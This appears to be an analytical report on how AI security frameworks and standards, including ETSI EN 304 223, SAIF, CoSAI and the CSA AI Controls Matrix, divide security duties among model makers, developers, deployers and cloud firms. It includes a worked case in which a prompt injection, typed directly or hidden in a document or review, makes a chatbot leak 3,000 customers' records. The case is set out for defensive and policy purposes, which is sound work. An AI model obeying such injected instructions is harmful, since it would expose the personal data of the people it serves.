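**The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI** begins with self-assessment. A company answers a questionnaire based on the AI Controls Matrix, and the alliance publishes the answers in a register. Publishing them helps because a customer or former employee may notice a false answer, but they are still the company's own account. A higher level adds certification to ISO/IEC 42001 by an outside auditor, though according to the alliance's own comparison, the standard covers many of the matrix's controls only in part.

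**ISO/IEC 42001 certification** assesses how an organisation manages its AI, not whether a particular model resists attack. The organisation chooses which of the standard's listed controls apply to it and must justify any it leaves out. It also defines its own test measures and the criteria for using them, and the auditor checks that the organisation has a sensible process and follows it. A certificate may cover only part of a company, so a customer should check that it includes the product on offer and ask for that product's test results.

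**NIST's control overlays** build on a catalogue that reduces vagueness by having each organisation fill in the details. The control on penetration testing, for example, has blanks for how often to test and which systems to include. An assessor can then check whether the organisation does what it specified. NIST also publishes assessment procedures, in which assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the controls. The overlays could fill in some of the blanks for particular uses of AI, which would stop organisations from setting themselves very easy requirements. But the overlays aren't final, so for now each organisation has to fill in the blanks itself.

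### Should the wording be stricter?

Flexible wording lets a single standard cover both a spam filter and a large language model. If ETSI required developers to try 300 prompt injections before every release, the maker of a spam filter that takes no instructions would have to run the tests for no benefit. Flexibility also helped get the text adopted. NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* attributes the AI industry's support to "reasonable/proportionate requirements". A stricter voluntary standard might have had fewer users.

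Attacks also change faster than standards do. ETSI published the first version of its text in April 2025, about 17 months before the deadline for national standards bodies to adopt the European standard. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft Copilot, came to light in mid-2025, so a fixed list of known exploits from that April couldn't have included it. A published list would also tempt developers to train their models to pass those particular tests, which would make the models look safer than they were.

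ETSI promised "more prescriptive specifications" for generative AI, where necessary, in its planned report, TR 104 159. ETSI's committee page, *TC SAI*, now lists a document on preventing harm from generative AI, which is probably that report. But most of the document's planned subjects lie outside AI security, so it may do little to settle how hard a developer should try to break its own model.

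The main argument against flexible wording is that it makes good and bad security look alike. Suppose one supplier spends £200,000 on outside testers and another spends £2,000 on an afternoon of testing by its own staff. If both can say they follow EN 304 223, a customer cannot easily tell them apart and may well choose the cheaper one. The careful supplier then has less reason to keep paying for outside testers. The AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative that promotes AI standards, expects EN 304 223 to make audit evidence easier to produce. This is probably true of inventories and policies, but suppliers can also easily produce well-organised records of weak tests.

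The argument for flexibility is good for the choice of tests but much weaker for records. ETSI could let the Developer choose the attacks but require it to write down, before testing, which attacks it will try, how many times, who will run them and what result would stop the release. It could then require, rather than only recommend, that the Developer give the results to System Operators. A firm could still set itself an easy test, but its customers could see that it had. A small developer that already tests its models properly would have to write perhaps one extra page per release.

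## Whom do the frameworks hold responsible, and for what?

The main frameworks give duties both to the companies that build AI systems and to those that use them, but they divide these duties differently. The Joint Guidelines place most of the responsibility on suppliers. EN 304 223 divides it between Developers and System Operators and often gives both the same duty, while CoSAI calls for exactly one party to be accountable for each activity. A company's duty under one framework can therefore be its supplier's under another.

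An insurer might use AI to summarise claims. A model company trained the language model, a software firm built the claims tool around it, a cloud firm supplies the computers, and the insurer's claims handlers read the summaries.

### Provider and user

NCSC and CISA start with two roles. The provider designs, deploys and maintains the system and prepares the data, while the user supplies inputs and receives outputs. A footnote defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An insurer that commissions a claims tool and puts its own brand on it is therefore a provider, even if its staff wrote none of the code.

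NCSC and CISA acknowledge that this simple picture fits fewer and fewer systems, because providers increasingly build on other companies' software, data and models. The software firm is the insurer's provider, but it is also a user of the model company's language model. The agencies apply secure by design to component providers because the users of those components, such as the software firm, usually can't see or judge the risks. The model company can also fix a flaw once for all its customers, who would otherwise each have to find it and work around it.

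But the model company may not know that the claims tool reads medical records or can approve payments. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software industry group BSA, also reasons from who has the relevant information, but concludes that companies shouldn't be given duties for things outside their control. The two arguments fit different risks. The model company is better placed to look for a backdoor in the weights, and the insurer to decide whether the tool needs medical records.

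NCSC and CISA partly allow for this. They say a provider should warn users about the risks that remain and state clearly which aspects of security are the users' job. Customers therefore bear some of the risk, but only after the provider has done what it can. The agencies don't explain who decides whether the provider has done enough.

### The five groups in EN 304 223

ETSI defines five groups:

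- A Developer is any business, organisation or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system.
- A System Operator is a business or organisation that deploys an AI system within its infrastructure or maintains it. A firm that deploys systems for others under contract also counts.
- A Data Custodian controls the permissions for and integrity of the data that an AI system uses, or sets the policies for using it. One system can have several.
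- End-users are the employees and consumers who use an AI system.
- Affected Entities are people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. Taken literally, that would include almost everyone on Earth, so ETSI presumably means those affected indirectly.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the insurer trained its own model and ran it, it would be both a Developer and a System Operator. ETSI notes that these roles are in addition to any the organisation has in law, such as controller under data protection rules.

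The table sorts all 72 provisions by who has to act. The last column counts those that contain at least one requirement.

| Who has to act | Provisions | With a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | 20 | 10 |
| System Operators alone | 12 | 9 |
| Developers and System Operators, same duty | 23 | 15 |
| Developers and System Operators, different duties | 4 | 4 |
| Data Custodians alone | 1 | 1 |
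| Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians | 3 | 3 |
| Those three and End-users | 1 | 1 |
| "Organizations", or nobody named | 8 | 6 |
| All | 72 | 49 |

(The Developers' 20 include one provision that names nobody but describes records only they would keep.)

Developers have many more provisions of their own than System Operators, but only one more that contains a requirement. Half of the Developers' provisions are only recommendations. Four of the System Operators' nine requirements are about keeping End-users informed, which takes fewer resources than most security work but is still mandatory.

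ETSI also labels most of its 13 principles with the groups they primarily apply to, but these labels are a rough guide at best. Principle 8, on documenting data, models and prompts, is labelled for Developers alone. That makes sense for training data, because only the company that collected it knows where it came from. It is less obvious for prompts, since the insurer's own staff may write the ones that tell the claims tool what to look for. In doing so they would presumably count as Developers, because they would be adapting the system.

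Data Custodians appear on the labels of only three principles (awareness, protecting assets and the supply chain), but none of the supply chain provisions assigns them a task. The only provision that applies to them alone is in Principle 2, on secure design, whose label omits them. It requires them to ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. At the insurer, the person in charge of medical records might therefore have to object if someone proposed reusing the claims model for marketing. ETSI gives this person some support by recommending that Developers verify that the system includes the controls the Data Custodian specified.

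Principle 10, on communicating with End-users, has no label. This looks like an oversight, but it matters little because four of the principle's five provisions begin with System Operators and the fifth names both System Operators and Developers.

Only one provision gives End-users a duty. It requires them and the three main groups to protect sensitive data "such as training or test data" from unauthorised access. This is reasonable for a claims handler, who could leak records by pasting them into an unapproved chatbot, but it makes little sense for a member of the public, who has no access to the training data and has probably never heard of EN 304 223. ETSI explains that it defined End-users as a group because the other groups have to inform and protect them.

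### Passing information down the chain

The four provisions that give Developers and System Operators different duties cover unresolved threats, the use of people's data, guidance on using the system, and security updates. In each, information or updates pass from one to the other and then to End-users.

Suppose the software firm discovers that text hidden in a claimant's letter can change the summary, and that it can't fully prevent this. The firm must tell the insurer, which can then include the threat in its own threat model and take steps the firm can't, such as removing the tool's power to approve payments. The insurer must also tell its claims handlers, who can then read the original letter before approving a large claim.

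The warning may not be very useful, however. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that it describe in detail the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. A software firm could meet the requirement with a sentence in its terms of service that the tool "may be vulnerable to manipulated documents".

ETSI's duty to report unresolved threats also has a gap further up the chain. Developers must warn System Operators, but not other Developers, and the model company and the software firm are both Developers. If the software firm runs the tool for the insurer, it probably also counts as a System Operator and is entitled to the warning. If it only sells the code, the model company could argue that it has no duty to warn the firm. The Joint Guidelines avoid this problem by asking providers to inform users "further down the supply chain", however many companies lie between them.

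The frameworks require companies to pass very little information back up the supply chain. No provision requires the insurer to tell the software firm about an attack, although the firm may have 50 other customers with the same weakness. ETSI requires published vulnerability disclosure policies, which give people somewhere to report a flaw, but nobody has to use them. CoSAI's framework, by Stout and colleagues, does better because it makes users responsible for reporting problems.

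Telling End-users about unresolved threats is also riskier when anyone can be an End-user. The insurer can warn 200 claims handlers in an internal email. A company with a public chatbot would have to warn everyone who uses it, including people who want to attack it. A general warning, such as advice not to enter bank details, would tell attackers little, but the "detailed descriptions" that ETSI recommends could help them. ETSI doesn't discuss this conflict.

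### Creators, consumers and cloud customers

Google's *Risks* defines two roles in SAIF. Model Creators train or develop AI models, for themselves or others, and Model Consumers use models to build products and applications. A "consumer" in SAIF is therefore a business, such as the software firm, not a member of the public. The insurer's claims handlers have neither role.

Google lists who can mitigate each of SAIF's 15 risks. It lists only model creators for four, including data poisoning and tampering with a model's source code. It lists only model consumers for five, including insecure output and unintended actions by agents. It lists both for the other six, including prompt injection and theft of the model. Google leaves testing, monitoring, incident response and governance out of this division because it wants everyone to do them.

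Cloud firms divide duties by the type of service a customer buys. Microsoft distinguishes software as a service (a finished application), platform as a service (ready-made models and tools for building one) and infrastructure as a service (little more than computers and storage). Customers who buy a finished application, such as Copilot, manage how people use it and secure the data those people put in or get out. Platform customers also secure the applications they build. Infrastructure customers, whose option Microsoft labels "BYO model", secure the models too.

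The principle that whoever controls a part of the system should secure it is sensible, because a cloud firm can't decide which of an insurer's employees should see medical records. It also helps customers see that a company that moves from a finished application to its own infrastructure to save money takes on work its supplier used to do. For instance, Stout and colleagues make the application developer responsible for the system prompt in a finished application, but the customer responsible for it on a platform or on infrastructure.

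Curry and Beanish apply the same approach to SAIF, dividing their advice on each control into what Google does and what the customer should consider. For example, Google filters the training data for its own Gemini models, and a customer that fine-tunes a model should clean the data it uses.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) divides suppliers more finely and has five roles:

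- A Model Provider develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones.
- An Orchestrated Service Provider offers a platform that connects models to a company's systems and governs their use.
- An Application Provider builds applications for end users on top of models.
- A Cloud Service Provider supplies the underlying infrastructure.
- An AI Customer uses AI services, platforms or applications.

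Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists the same five for the June 2026 edition. The matrix records which suppliers own or share each control, and the alliance publishes separate guidelines for each role, though these overlap. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the section on risk-based audits contains three long points that apply equally to model, platform and application providers. The only sentence specific to application providers is advice to concentrate on integration security, checks on inputs and outputs, and protecting users. The overlap may be smaller on other subjects, since the roles should have much in common on audits.

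### CoSAI's layers and personas

CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* has the most detailed scheme, with five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Cloud firms' diagrams typically have three, for usage, applications and platform. The paper says the model provider layer fills a gap in earlier schemes, which neglected where the model came from.

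Stout and colleagues then define eight "personas", or types of actor, and place each in one or more layers.

| Persona | What it does | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model Provider | Develops, trains, evaluates and tunes models | Model provider |
| AI Platform Provider | Supplies computing power and platform services | Platform |
| AI Model Serving | Runs the software through which a model answers requests | Platform |
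| Agentic Platform and Framework Provider | Supplies tools for building and running agents | Application, platform |
| Application Developer | Builds models into products and services | Application |
| Data Provider | Supplies data for training, evaluation or use | Information |
| AI System Governance | Sets security rules and checks compliance | Business and usage |
| AI System User | Uses AI applications without building or running them | Business and usage |

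Separating model serving from the platform is useful because a company can run a model on someone else's computers. The party that serves the model is supposed to notice if an attacker swaps the model file as it loads, while the platform provider is supposed to keep intruders out of the machines. Neither EN 304 223 nor SAIF distinguishes these jobs. EN 304 223 has no separate role for cloud firms, but it recommends that Developers and System Operators use their contracts with those firms to support compliance.

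### One accountable party, or two?

CoSAI's main rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Stout and colleagues call a party accountable if it answers for the result and responsible if it does the work. For example, the cloud platform is responsible for managing identities and access, but the organisation that uses the AI is accountable. If a former employee of the insurer can still log in, the insurer is accountable, even though the cloud firm runs the login system.

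The rule exists because unclear ownership slows the response to an incident. Stout and colleagues warn that when several suppliers could each be at fault, teams fall into a "finger-pointing cycle" while the problem continues. An insurer that has agreed in advance who must shut off the claims tool can do it in minutes.

EN 304 223, by contrast, gives Developers and System Operators the same duty in 23 provisions. Most of these cause no problems. For example, the software firm and the insurer each need their own incident plan. Problems can arise when either party could do a single job, as in the three provisions that apply to Developers "and/or" System Operators. These cover the initial assessment of risks, making human oversight possible, and building the technical measures for oversight where it serves as a risk control. The software firm could leave out a screen for checking summaries because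 it expects the insurer to add one, while the insurer assumes that the tool came with everything it needed.

Two parties checking for flaws can still be better than one. Suppose each would miss a flaw 20% of the time. If they check independently, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if each is less careful because it knows the other is also checking, and misses the flaw half the time, both miss it 25% of the time, which is worse than one careful check. It is probably best for both to test and for one to be accountable for the decision to release. CoSAI's rule permits this because it requires only accountability to be undivided. ETSI gives each party its own testing duty but doesn't specify who is accountable for the whole system.

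Stout and colleagues don't always follow their own rule. For the most autonomous agents, they give the agent platform and the application developer "shared accountability". Their tables also put the end user and the organisation in one column, so a claims handler and the insurer appear as a single accountable party. Their summary of service types describes every layer of infrastructure as a service as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", which by their definitions would put both sides in charge. This is probably a drafting error, since the appendix divides the layers more clearly, with the customer running the AI software and the provider running the computers, storage and networks.

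Being accountable also has no automatic consequence. Stout and colleagues leave penalties and liability to the law and to contracts, and advise companies to cover both in agreements with each supplier.

### Translating the roles

The EU's AI Act has two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A footnote in the Joint Guidelines gives a closely similar definition. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The table shows the nearest equivalent in each scheme to each party in the insurance example.

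| Party | Joint Guidelines | EN 304 223 | SAIF | CoSAI | AI Controls Matrix | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider | Developer | Model Creator | Model Provider | Model Provider | Provider |
| Software firm that builds the tool | Provider, and user of the model | Developer; also System Operator if it runs the tool | Model Consumer | Application Developer | Application Provider | Provider |
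| Insurer that runs the tool | User | System Operator | None, unless it builds something with the model | AI System Governance | AI Customer | Deployer |
| Claims handler | User | End-user | None | AI System User | None; works for the AI Customer | None; works for the deployer |
| Whoever controls the claims data | None | Data Custodian | None | Data Provider, or AI System Governance | None | None |
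| Cloud firm | None | None, unless it deploys the system under contract | None | AI Platform Provider; sometimes AI Model Serving | Cloud Service Provider or Orchestrated Service Provider | Usually none |

The frameworks can use the same word for different parties. "Provider" covers the software firm in the Joint Guidelines, but the AI Controls Matrix has four kinds of provider. A "consumer" is a business in SAIF and a member of the public in EN 304 223. Stout and colleagues map their personas to the ISO vocabulary, and they acknowledge that under it an application developer is both a provider to its own customers and a customer of the model company. A contract that makes "the provider" responsible for testing could therefore refer to any of several companies, so naming the company and the task would be safer.

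ETSI says only that, under the AI Act, Developers "can be" providers and System Operators "can be" deployers. For example, a laboratory that trains a model but never releases or uses it is a Developer. It would not normally be a provider, because it hasn't put a system on the market or into service.

The roles in the data row match least closely. A Data Custodian controls permissions and sets policies, while CoSAI's Data Provider supplies data to someone else. The insurer's head of records is clearly a Data Custodian, but supplies no data to an outside company if the model runs in-house. A data broker that sells a set of old claims is clearly a Data Provider, but may lose all control over the data after the sale.

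Translation fails most seriously when an operator adapts a model, for example if the insurer downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on 40,000 old claims and uses the result only in its own offices.

- In EN 304 223, it becomes a Developer as well as a System Operator, because it has adapted a model. The 20 provisions for Developers alone now apply to it, although a few have no effect. For example, it need not publish hashes for a model that it shares with nobody.
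- In SAIF, it becomes a Model Creator, since Google's *SAIF Map* includes those who fine-tune models for their own use. It would take on some of a creator's concerns even without fine-tuning, because Google Cloud advises consumers that store models themselves to consider the same storage risks as creators.
- In the AI Controls Matrix, it probably remains an AI Customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a Model Provider as one that "develops, trains, and distributes" models, and the insurer distributes nothing.
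- In CoSAI's framework, the answer is unclear. Stout and colleagues count companies that significantly modify models "for distribution" as Model Providers, which leaves out the insurer. They describe Application Developers as making only light changes, such as writing prompts. Yet their table makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning. Read literally, the company that published the open model would have to answer for work it knows nothing about.
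- Under the AI Act, ETSI notes that a System Operator can also become a provider "if they make changes to the system". The Act itself is narrower. For high-risk systems, one way for a deployer to become the provider is to make a substantial modification, so a small adjustment might not be enough.

The same work can therefore make the insurer a developer under two schemes and a customer under a third. EN 304 223 takes the safest approach, because fine-tuning can introduce poisoned data or weaken a model's defences, and only the insurer can check for these problems. But ETSI doesn't explain how much adaptation makes a company a Developer. If writing a system prompt is enough, almost every company that sets up a chatbot qualifies.

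ETSI also treats the insurer and the original model company as the same kind of party. The insurer can document its 40,000 claims but not the web pages the original company trained the model on. A fair reading is that each should document its own data, and it would help if ETSI said so.

### Do firms' schemes shift duties to customers?

Firms that sell AI have a financial reason to leave security to their customers. Several of the optional measures that Curry and Beanish suggest are Google products, such as Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses. The table compares seven duties to check whether the texts reflect this financial interest. "Customer" means a company that obtains a model, a platform or a finished system from another company.

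| Duty | Agencies or ETSI | Industry scheme | Which asks more of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting queries so that nobody can copy the model | Developer that offers the interface (ETSI) | Model Consumer (SAIF) | SAIF |
| Setting secure defaults | Provider (Joint Guidelines) | Google blocks incoming traffic; customer restricts outgoing traffic (Google Cloud) | Google Cloud |
| Attacking the system to test it | System Operator tests before deployment, with the Developer's support (ETSI) | AI Customer holds regular red-team exercises (AI Controls Matrix) | AI Controls Matrix |
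| Controlling who has access | Developer and System Operator (ETSI) | Using organisation accountable (CoSAI) | CoSAI |
| Governing the training data of an open model | Developer documents its origin (ETSI) | Customer that hosts the model (CoSAI) | CoSAI |
| Filtering the model's output | Provider (Joint Guidelines) | Model provider accountable, using organisation responsible (CoSAI) | About equal |
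| Checking training data for poison | Developer, System Operator and Data Custodian, according to their access (ETSI) | Model Creator (SAIF) | ETSI |

The industry schemes require more of the customer in five of the seven cases. This supports the suspicion, but the seven duties are not a random sample and some of the differences are small. Google's default for outgoing traffic, for example, could be stricter, but a firewall that blocked all traffic in both directions would stop most new applications from working. NCSC and CISA themselves ask only that configurable defaults be "broadly secure against common threats".

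The difference over red teaming is larger. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) says auditors should ensure that customers regularly attack their own AI applications, use the findings to improve their checks on inputs, and don't rely solely on their suppliers' audits. This is good advice for the insurer, but the alliance's definition of an AI Customer also covers a ten-person accountancy firm that subscribes to a writing assistant. That firm can't sensibly run red-team exercises, so it would have to persuade an auditor that the control didn't apply.

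CoSAI conflicts most clearly with the agencies on open models. Stout and colleagues give customers that run AI on rented infrastructure "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior", including companies that deploy Llama or Mistral models. Such a company has never seen the training data, and NCSC and CISA argue that the supplier should take responsibility when the user lacks this kind of information. In CoSAI's defence, the publisher of a free model may have no contract with the company and may not know it exists, so someone closer to the deployment has to decide whether the model is fit for the job. But that is a much smaller duty than answering for how someone else collected the training data.

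Some results also go against the suspicion. Google makes creators alone responsible for data poisoning, although a customer that fine-tunes a model becomes a creator. It also makes creators alone responsible for excessive collection of user data, even though the software firm could easily collect too much. Of the 17 activities in CoSAI's tables, the organisation that uses the AI is accountable for seven, and the application developer and the model provider for four each. Most of the organisation's seven are things only it can do, such as training its staff, writing its usage policy and finding unapproved tools. The cloud platform is accountable for only one, computing infrastructure, which benefits the cloud companies among CoSAI's members but also follows from how little of the AI they control in that role.

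EN 304 223 does not consistently favor the customer either. Three quarters of its provisions for System Operators alone contain a requirement, compared with half of those for Developers alone. The Joint Guidelines are the exception, because they start with what the supplier can do and leave the rest to the customer. The other schemes start with who controls each part.

Dividing duties by control works well when the party in control also has the information it needs. The insurer can secure the claims tool much better if it knows what data the model was trained on and how the tool is likely to fail. ETSI requires Developers to document how they designed their systems, but only recommends that they share this documentation with System Operators. Requiring them to share it would probably help customers more than reassigning a few duties.

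## Who answers when a chatbot leaks customer data?

If a prompt injection gets a chatbot to reveal customers' personal data, the main frameworks divide responsibility among several companies. All the frameworks make whoever built the chatbot responsible for limiting the data it can reach. Suppliers' contracts put far more of the responsibility on the company that deploys the chatbot. A Canadian tribunal also held an airline liable when the chatbot it deployed misled a passenger.

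### One leak, four parties

The example comes from CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). An attacker's prompt gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot, which then reveals personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties:

- The model provider trained the language model. It answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
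- The cloud platform hosts the system. It answers for protections such as keeping its customers' processes separate, which limits how far an attack can spread.
- The application developer built the chatbot. It answers for guardrails, checks on inputs, and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
- The deploying company offers the chatbot to the public. It answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and having incident procedures ready.

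Who is responsible for a leak depends partly on why the chatbot could read the data, which CoSAI doesn't explain. Suppose a furniture retailer's chatbot answers questions about orders. A software firm built it and gave it a database login that can read every customer's record. Someone types in an injected instruction, and the chatbot lists the names and addresses of 3,000 people.

If the retailer specified that the chatbot could read only the logged-in customer's orders, the software firm failed to enforce that rule. If the retailer insisted on full access so that its staff could use the same tool, it made the bad decision. If nobody wrote a rule, both failed, because the retailer should have set one and the software firm should have asked for one.

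### The same leak under the other frameworks

NCSC and CISA would probably count the model company, the software firm and the retailer as providers, including the retailer because the chatbot carries its name. All three should therefore control what data their systems can access and test those systems before release.

Under EN 304 223, the model company and the software firm are Developers and the retailer is a System Operator. ETSI has provisions on five subjects that matter here:

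- **Permissions (5.1.2-6).** Developers and System Operators must both ensure that the chatbot has only the permissions it needs on other systems. A login that reads every order fails this test.
- **Unresolved threats (5.1.3-2).** Developers must tell the retailer about threats they can't resolve, and the retailer must tell its shoppers.
- **Testing (5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2).** Developers must test what they release, and the retailer must test the chatbot before deploying it. A tester who logged in as one customer and asked for another's order might have found the flaw in minutes.
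- **Logging (5.4.2-1).** The retailer must log what the system and its users do, which should help it work out whose records leaked.
- **Incident support (5.3.1-3).** Developers and the retailer should help the people affected to limit the damage, but this is only a recommendation.

In SAIF, Google lists both model creators and model consumers (here, the software firm) as able to mitigate prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive data. The over-broad login fits better under "rogue actions", a risk that Google links to excessive access and assigns to consumers alone. Google notes that prompt injection can happen even when all the connected software is secure, so fixing the login would limit the damage without stopping the attack.

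The table shows what each party would have to answer for.

| Party | Joint Guidelines | EN 304 223 | SAIF | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Protections in the model; warnings about remaining risks | Testing; reporting unresolved threats | Prompt injection; data disclosure | The model's susceptibility; documenting it |
| Cloud platform | Nothing, unless it supplies an AI component | Nothing directly | No role | Keeping customers' processes separate |
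| Application developer | Data access; guardrails; testing | Permissions; testing; reporting unresolved threats | Prompt injection; data disclosure; rogue actions | Guardrails; input checks; data access controls |
| Deploying company | Same as the developer, if the chatbot carries its name | Permissions; testing; logging; warning shoppers | No role, unless it builds with the model | Data classification; access rules; incident procedures |

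All four documents make the application developer responsible for limiting access to the database. This is their most useful point of agreement, because the limit holds no matter how clever a prompt injection is. All four also give the model provider some responsibility for prompt injection.

### Where two parties answer, or nobody does

ETSI's provision on permissions applies equally to the software firm and the retailer. If each had assumed that the other had checked the login, both would have failed to conform.

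CoSAI breaks its own rule that each layer should have one accountable party. Its table of the evidence each layer should produce lists two parties for three of the five layers. For the information layer, these are the organisation using the AI and the model provider. Presumably the retailer answers for its customer records and the model provider for its training data, but the table doesn't separate them. Read literally, it makes the model provider jointly accountable for the retailer's customer records, which the provider has never seen.

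The answer can also depend on how the attacker's text reached the model. CoSAI makes the cloud customer, here the retailer, accountable for what users type. If the attacker had instead hidden the instruction in a product review that the chatbot retrieved, the retailer would be accountable on infrastructure it ran itself, the application developer would be accountable in a finished application, and accountability would be "shared" on a rented platform. Yet in the worked example, the application developer is accountable for checking inputs. These assignments are compatible if the retailer is accountable for the text and the application developer for the filter, but that distinction would be hard to apply during an emergency.

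Some jobs have no clear owner, starting with running the response across all four companies. The retailer has its incident procedures, but only the cloud platform or the software firm may be able to disconnect the chatbot quickly. CoSAI asks who owns detection, containment and removal of the attack in exactly this case, but as a sample prompt for readers to give to a language model along with the framework. It doesn't print an answer.

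The frameworks don't clearly require anyone to tell the 3,000 people either. ETSI's recommendation on incident support comes closest, but it suggests agreeing on the process in contracts with End-users. Some of the 3,000 may never have used the chatbot and would have no such contract. Data protection law often requires companies to notify people, which may be why the drafters left this requirement out.

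An attack can also succeed even though everyone took reasonable care. No model provider can currently eliminate prompt injection, so making the provider accountable for its model's susceptibility means, in practice, that it reduces the risk and documents what remains, while someone else bears the loss.

### If the retailer fine-tuned the model itself

Suppose the retailer had downloaded an open model, fine-tuned it on 20,000 old support conversations and run it on rented computers. The software firm still built the chatbot and set up the login.

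Most of the model provider's duties now move to the retailer. Like the insurer that fine-tuned a model, the retailer becomes a Developer as well as a System Operator under EN 304 223, and a Model Creator in SAIF. It was already a provider under the Joint Guidelines. EN 304 223 requires it to rerun evaluations on the downloaded model (5.2.3-3) and, if the model was poorly documented or poorly secured, to assess the risk and add controls (5.2.3-2.1). It must also share its written justification for choosing such a model with End-users (5.2.3-2.2), so both shoppers and attackers could read it.

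CoSAI holds companies that run their own models accountable for how those models behave, but its table on prompts makes the model provider accountable for built-in safety prompts, even on raw infrastructure. If "model provider" means the open model's original publisher, the publisher would have to answer for safeguards that the retailer may have removed or weakened. It would be fairer to hold the publisher accountable for the model as released and make the retailer answer for any changes.

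Fine-tuning creates a second way for the data to leak, because the model may have memorised names and addresses from the old conversations. Google counts the disclosure of such tuning data as a separate risk. A narrower database login would not prevent it. Investigators would need to find out whether the addresses came from the database or the model's weights, and they could probably tell from a log of the chatbot's database queries. If the addresses came from the weights, the retailer has much less reason to blame the software firm.

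### What suppliers' terms say

The frameworks don't decide who pays, and suppliers' standard terms are much less generous to the retailer than the frameworks are.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out language models through its Bedrock service. AWS states in *Prompt injection security*, a page in the Bedrock documentation, that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". AWS compares this to its database services, where it secures the database engine and customers prevent SQL injection in their own applications.

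The comparison is weak because, as David C pointed out, language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. AWS still recommends such queries here, along with removing special characters from inputs. These measures can protect the database from malicious SQL, but they won't stop a model from following instructions in plain English, so AWS leaves its customers with a problem that nobody has solved.

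AWS sells a "guardrail" that customers can add to screen for prompt attacks, and in separate guidance it tells them that switching on these filters is "an essential requirement". If the filters are essential, NCSC and CISA's principle of secure defaults suggests that AWS should switch them on itself. However, filters also block some innocent messages, and a company that uses a model only on its own trusted files may not need them.

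AWS's *Security incident response* divides responsibility similarly. AWS handles incidents in Bedrock itself, and customers handle those on their own side. In the retailer's case, Bedrock would have worked as designed, so the retailer would probably have to run the response.

OpenAI goes into more detail in the May 2025 version of its services agreement for businesses. If the retailer had signed it, several clauses would matter:

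- The retailer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through its chatbot. That appears to include the attacker.
- It must not permit users to bypass OpenAI's protective measures. A lawyer could argue about whether a company "permits" an attack it tried to stop.
- It is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs".
- If someone sues OpenAI over the retailer's chatbot, the retailer must cover OpenAI's costs.
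- Each side's total liability is limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions that include gross negligence and the duty to cover the other side's costs.

Suppose the retailer pays £1,500 a month and the leak costs it £400,000. Even if it could show that OpenAI was at fault, it would normally recover at most £18,000, or 4.5% of its loss. But if the 3,000 shoppers sued OpenAI, the retailer might have to pay on OpenAI's behalf, with no such limit. OpenAI similarly promises to cover its customers without limit against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, but not for leaks through a customer's application.

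OpenAI accepts some responsibility for security by promising to follow its stated security measures and to provide an independent audit report on request. If it breaks that promise, it can be liable for indirect losses such as lost profits, although the 12-month limit still applies. It also warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation. Documenting a model's weakness to prompt injection, as CoSAI asks, may therefore also protect the model's developer, because a model that fails in the documented way still matches its documentation.

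Newer terms follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make people who build customised versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for their configurations and for the output based on them. The terms do not mention prompt injection.

Suppliers may take a similar position when outsiders report flaws. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion article in Security Boulevard, says that AI vendors "almost universally" treated the flaws reported by the writer's security company, including prompt injections, as outside their responsibility. This is weak evidence, because the article names neither the vendors nor the flaws and the company has an interest in the subject, but it is consistent with the published terms.

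OpenAI contributed to the Joint Guidelines and helped found CoSAI. Its contract isn't strictly inconsistent with that work, though it may look hypocritical. A company can work hard to make its model resist attacks and still refuse to insure every customer against them. But a supplier that risks losing only a year's fees has a much weaker financial reason to fix the model than NCSC and CISA's principle implies it should have.

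### The airline chatbot ruling

A harmed customer may not care how the companies divided their duties, and one tribunal did not consider the question. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. It said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction, but didn't get it.

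In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

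The decision doesn't mention a model provider, a cloud platform or an outside developer. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the tribunal had no information about how roles were divided. In a post about its framework, CoSAI (2026) attributes the case to a gap in accountability, writing that nobody inside the airline was clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise. That may be true, but the tribunal made no such finding.

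The ruling is also a limited guide to data leaks, because it concerned a false statement and small-claims decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms as well, but failed because it never supplied the relevant part, so a better-prepared company might do better. In a case about a leak, a court would probably consider what the retailer did to prevent it, and the software firm's warnings and test results could then matter a great deal.

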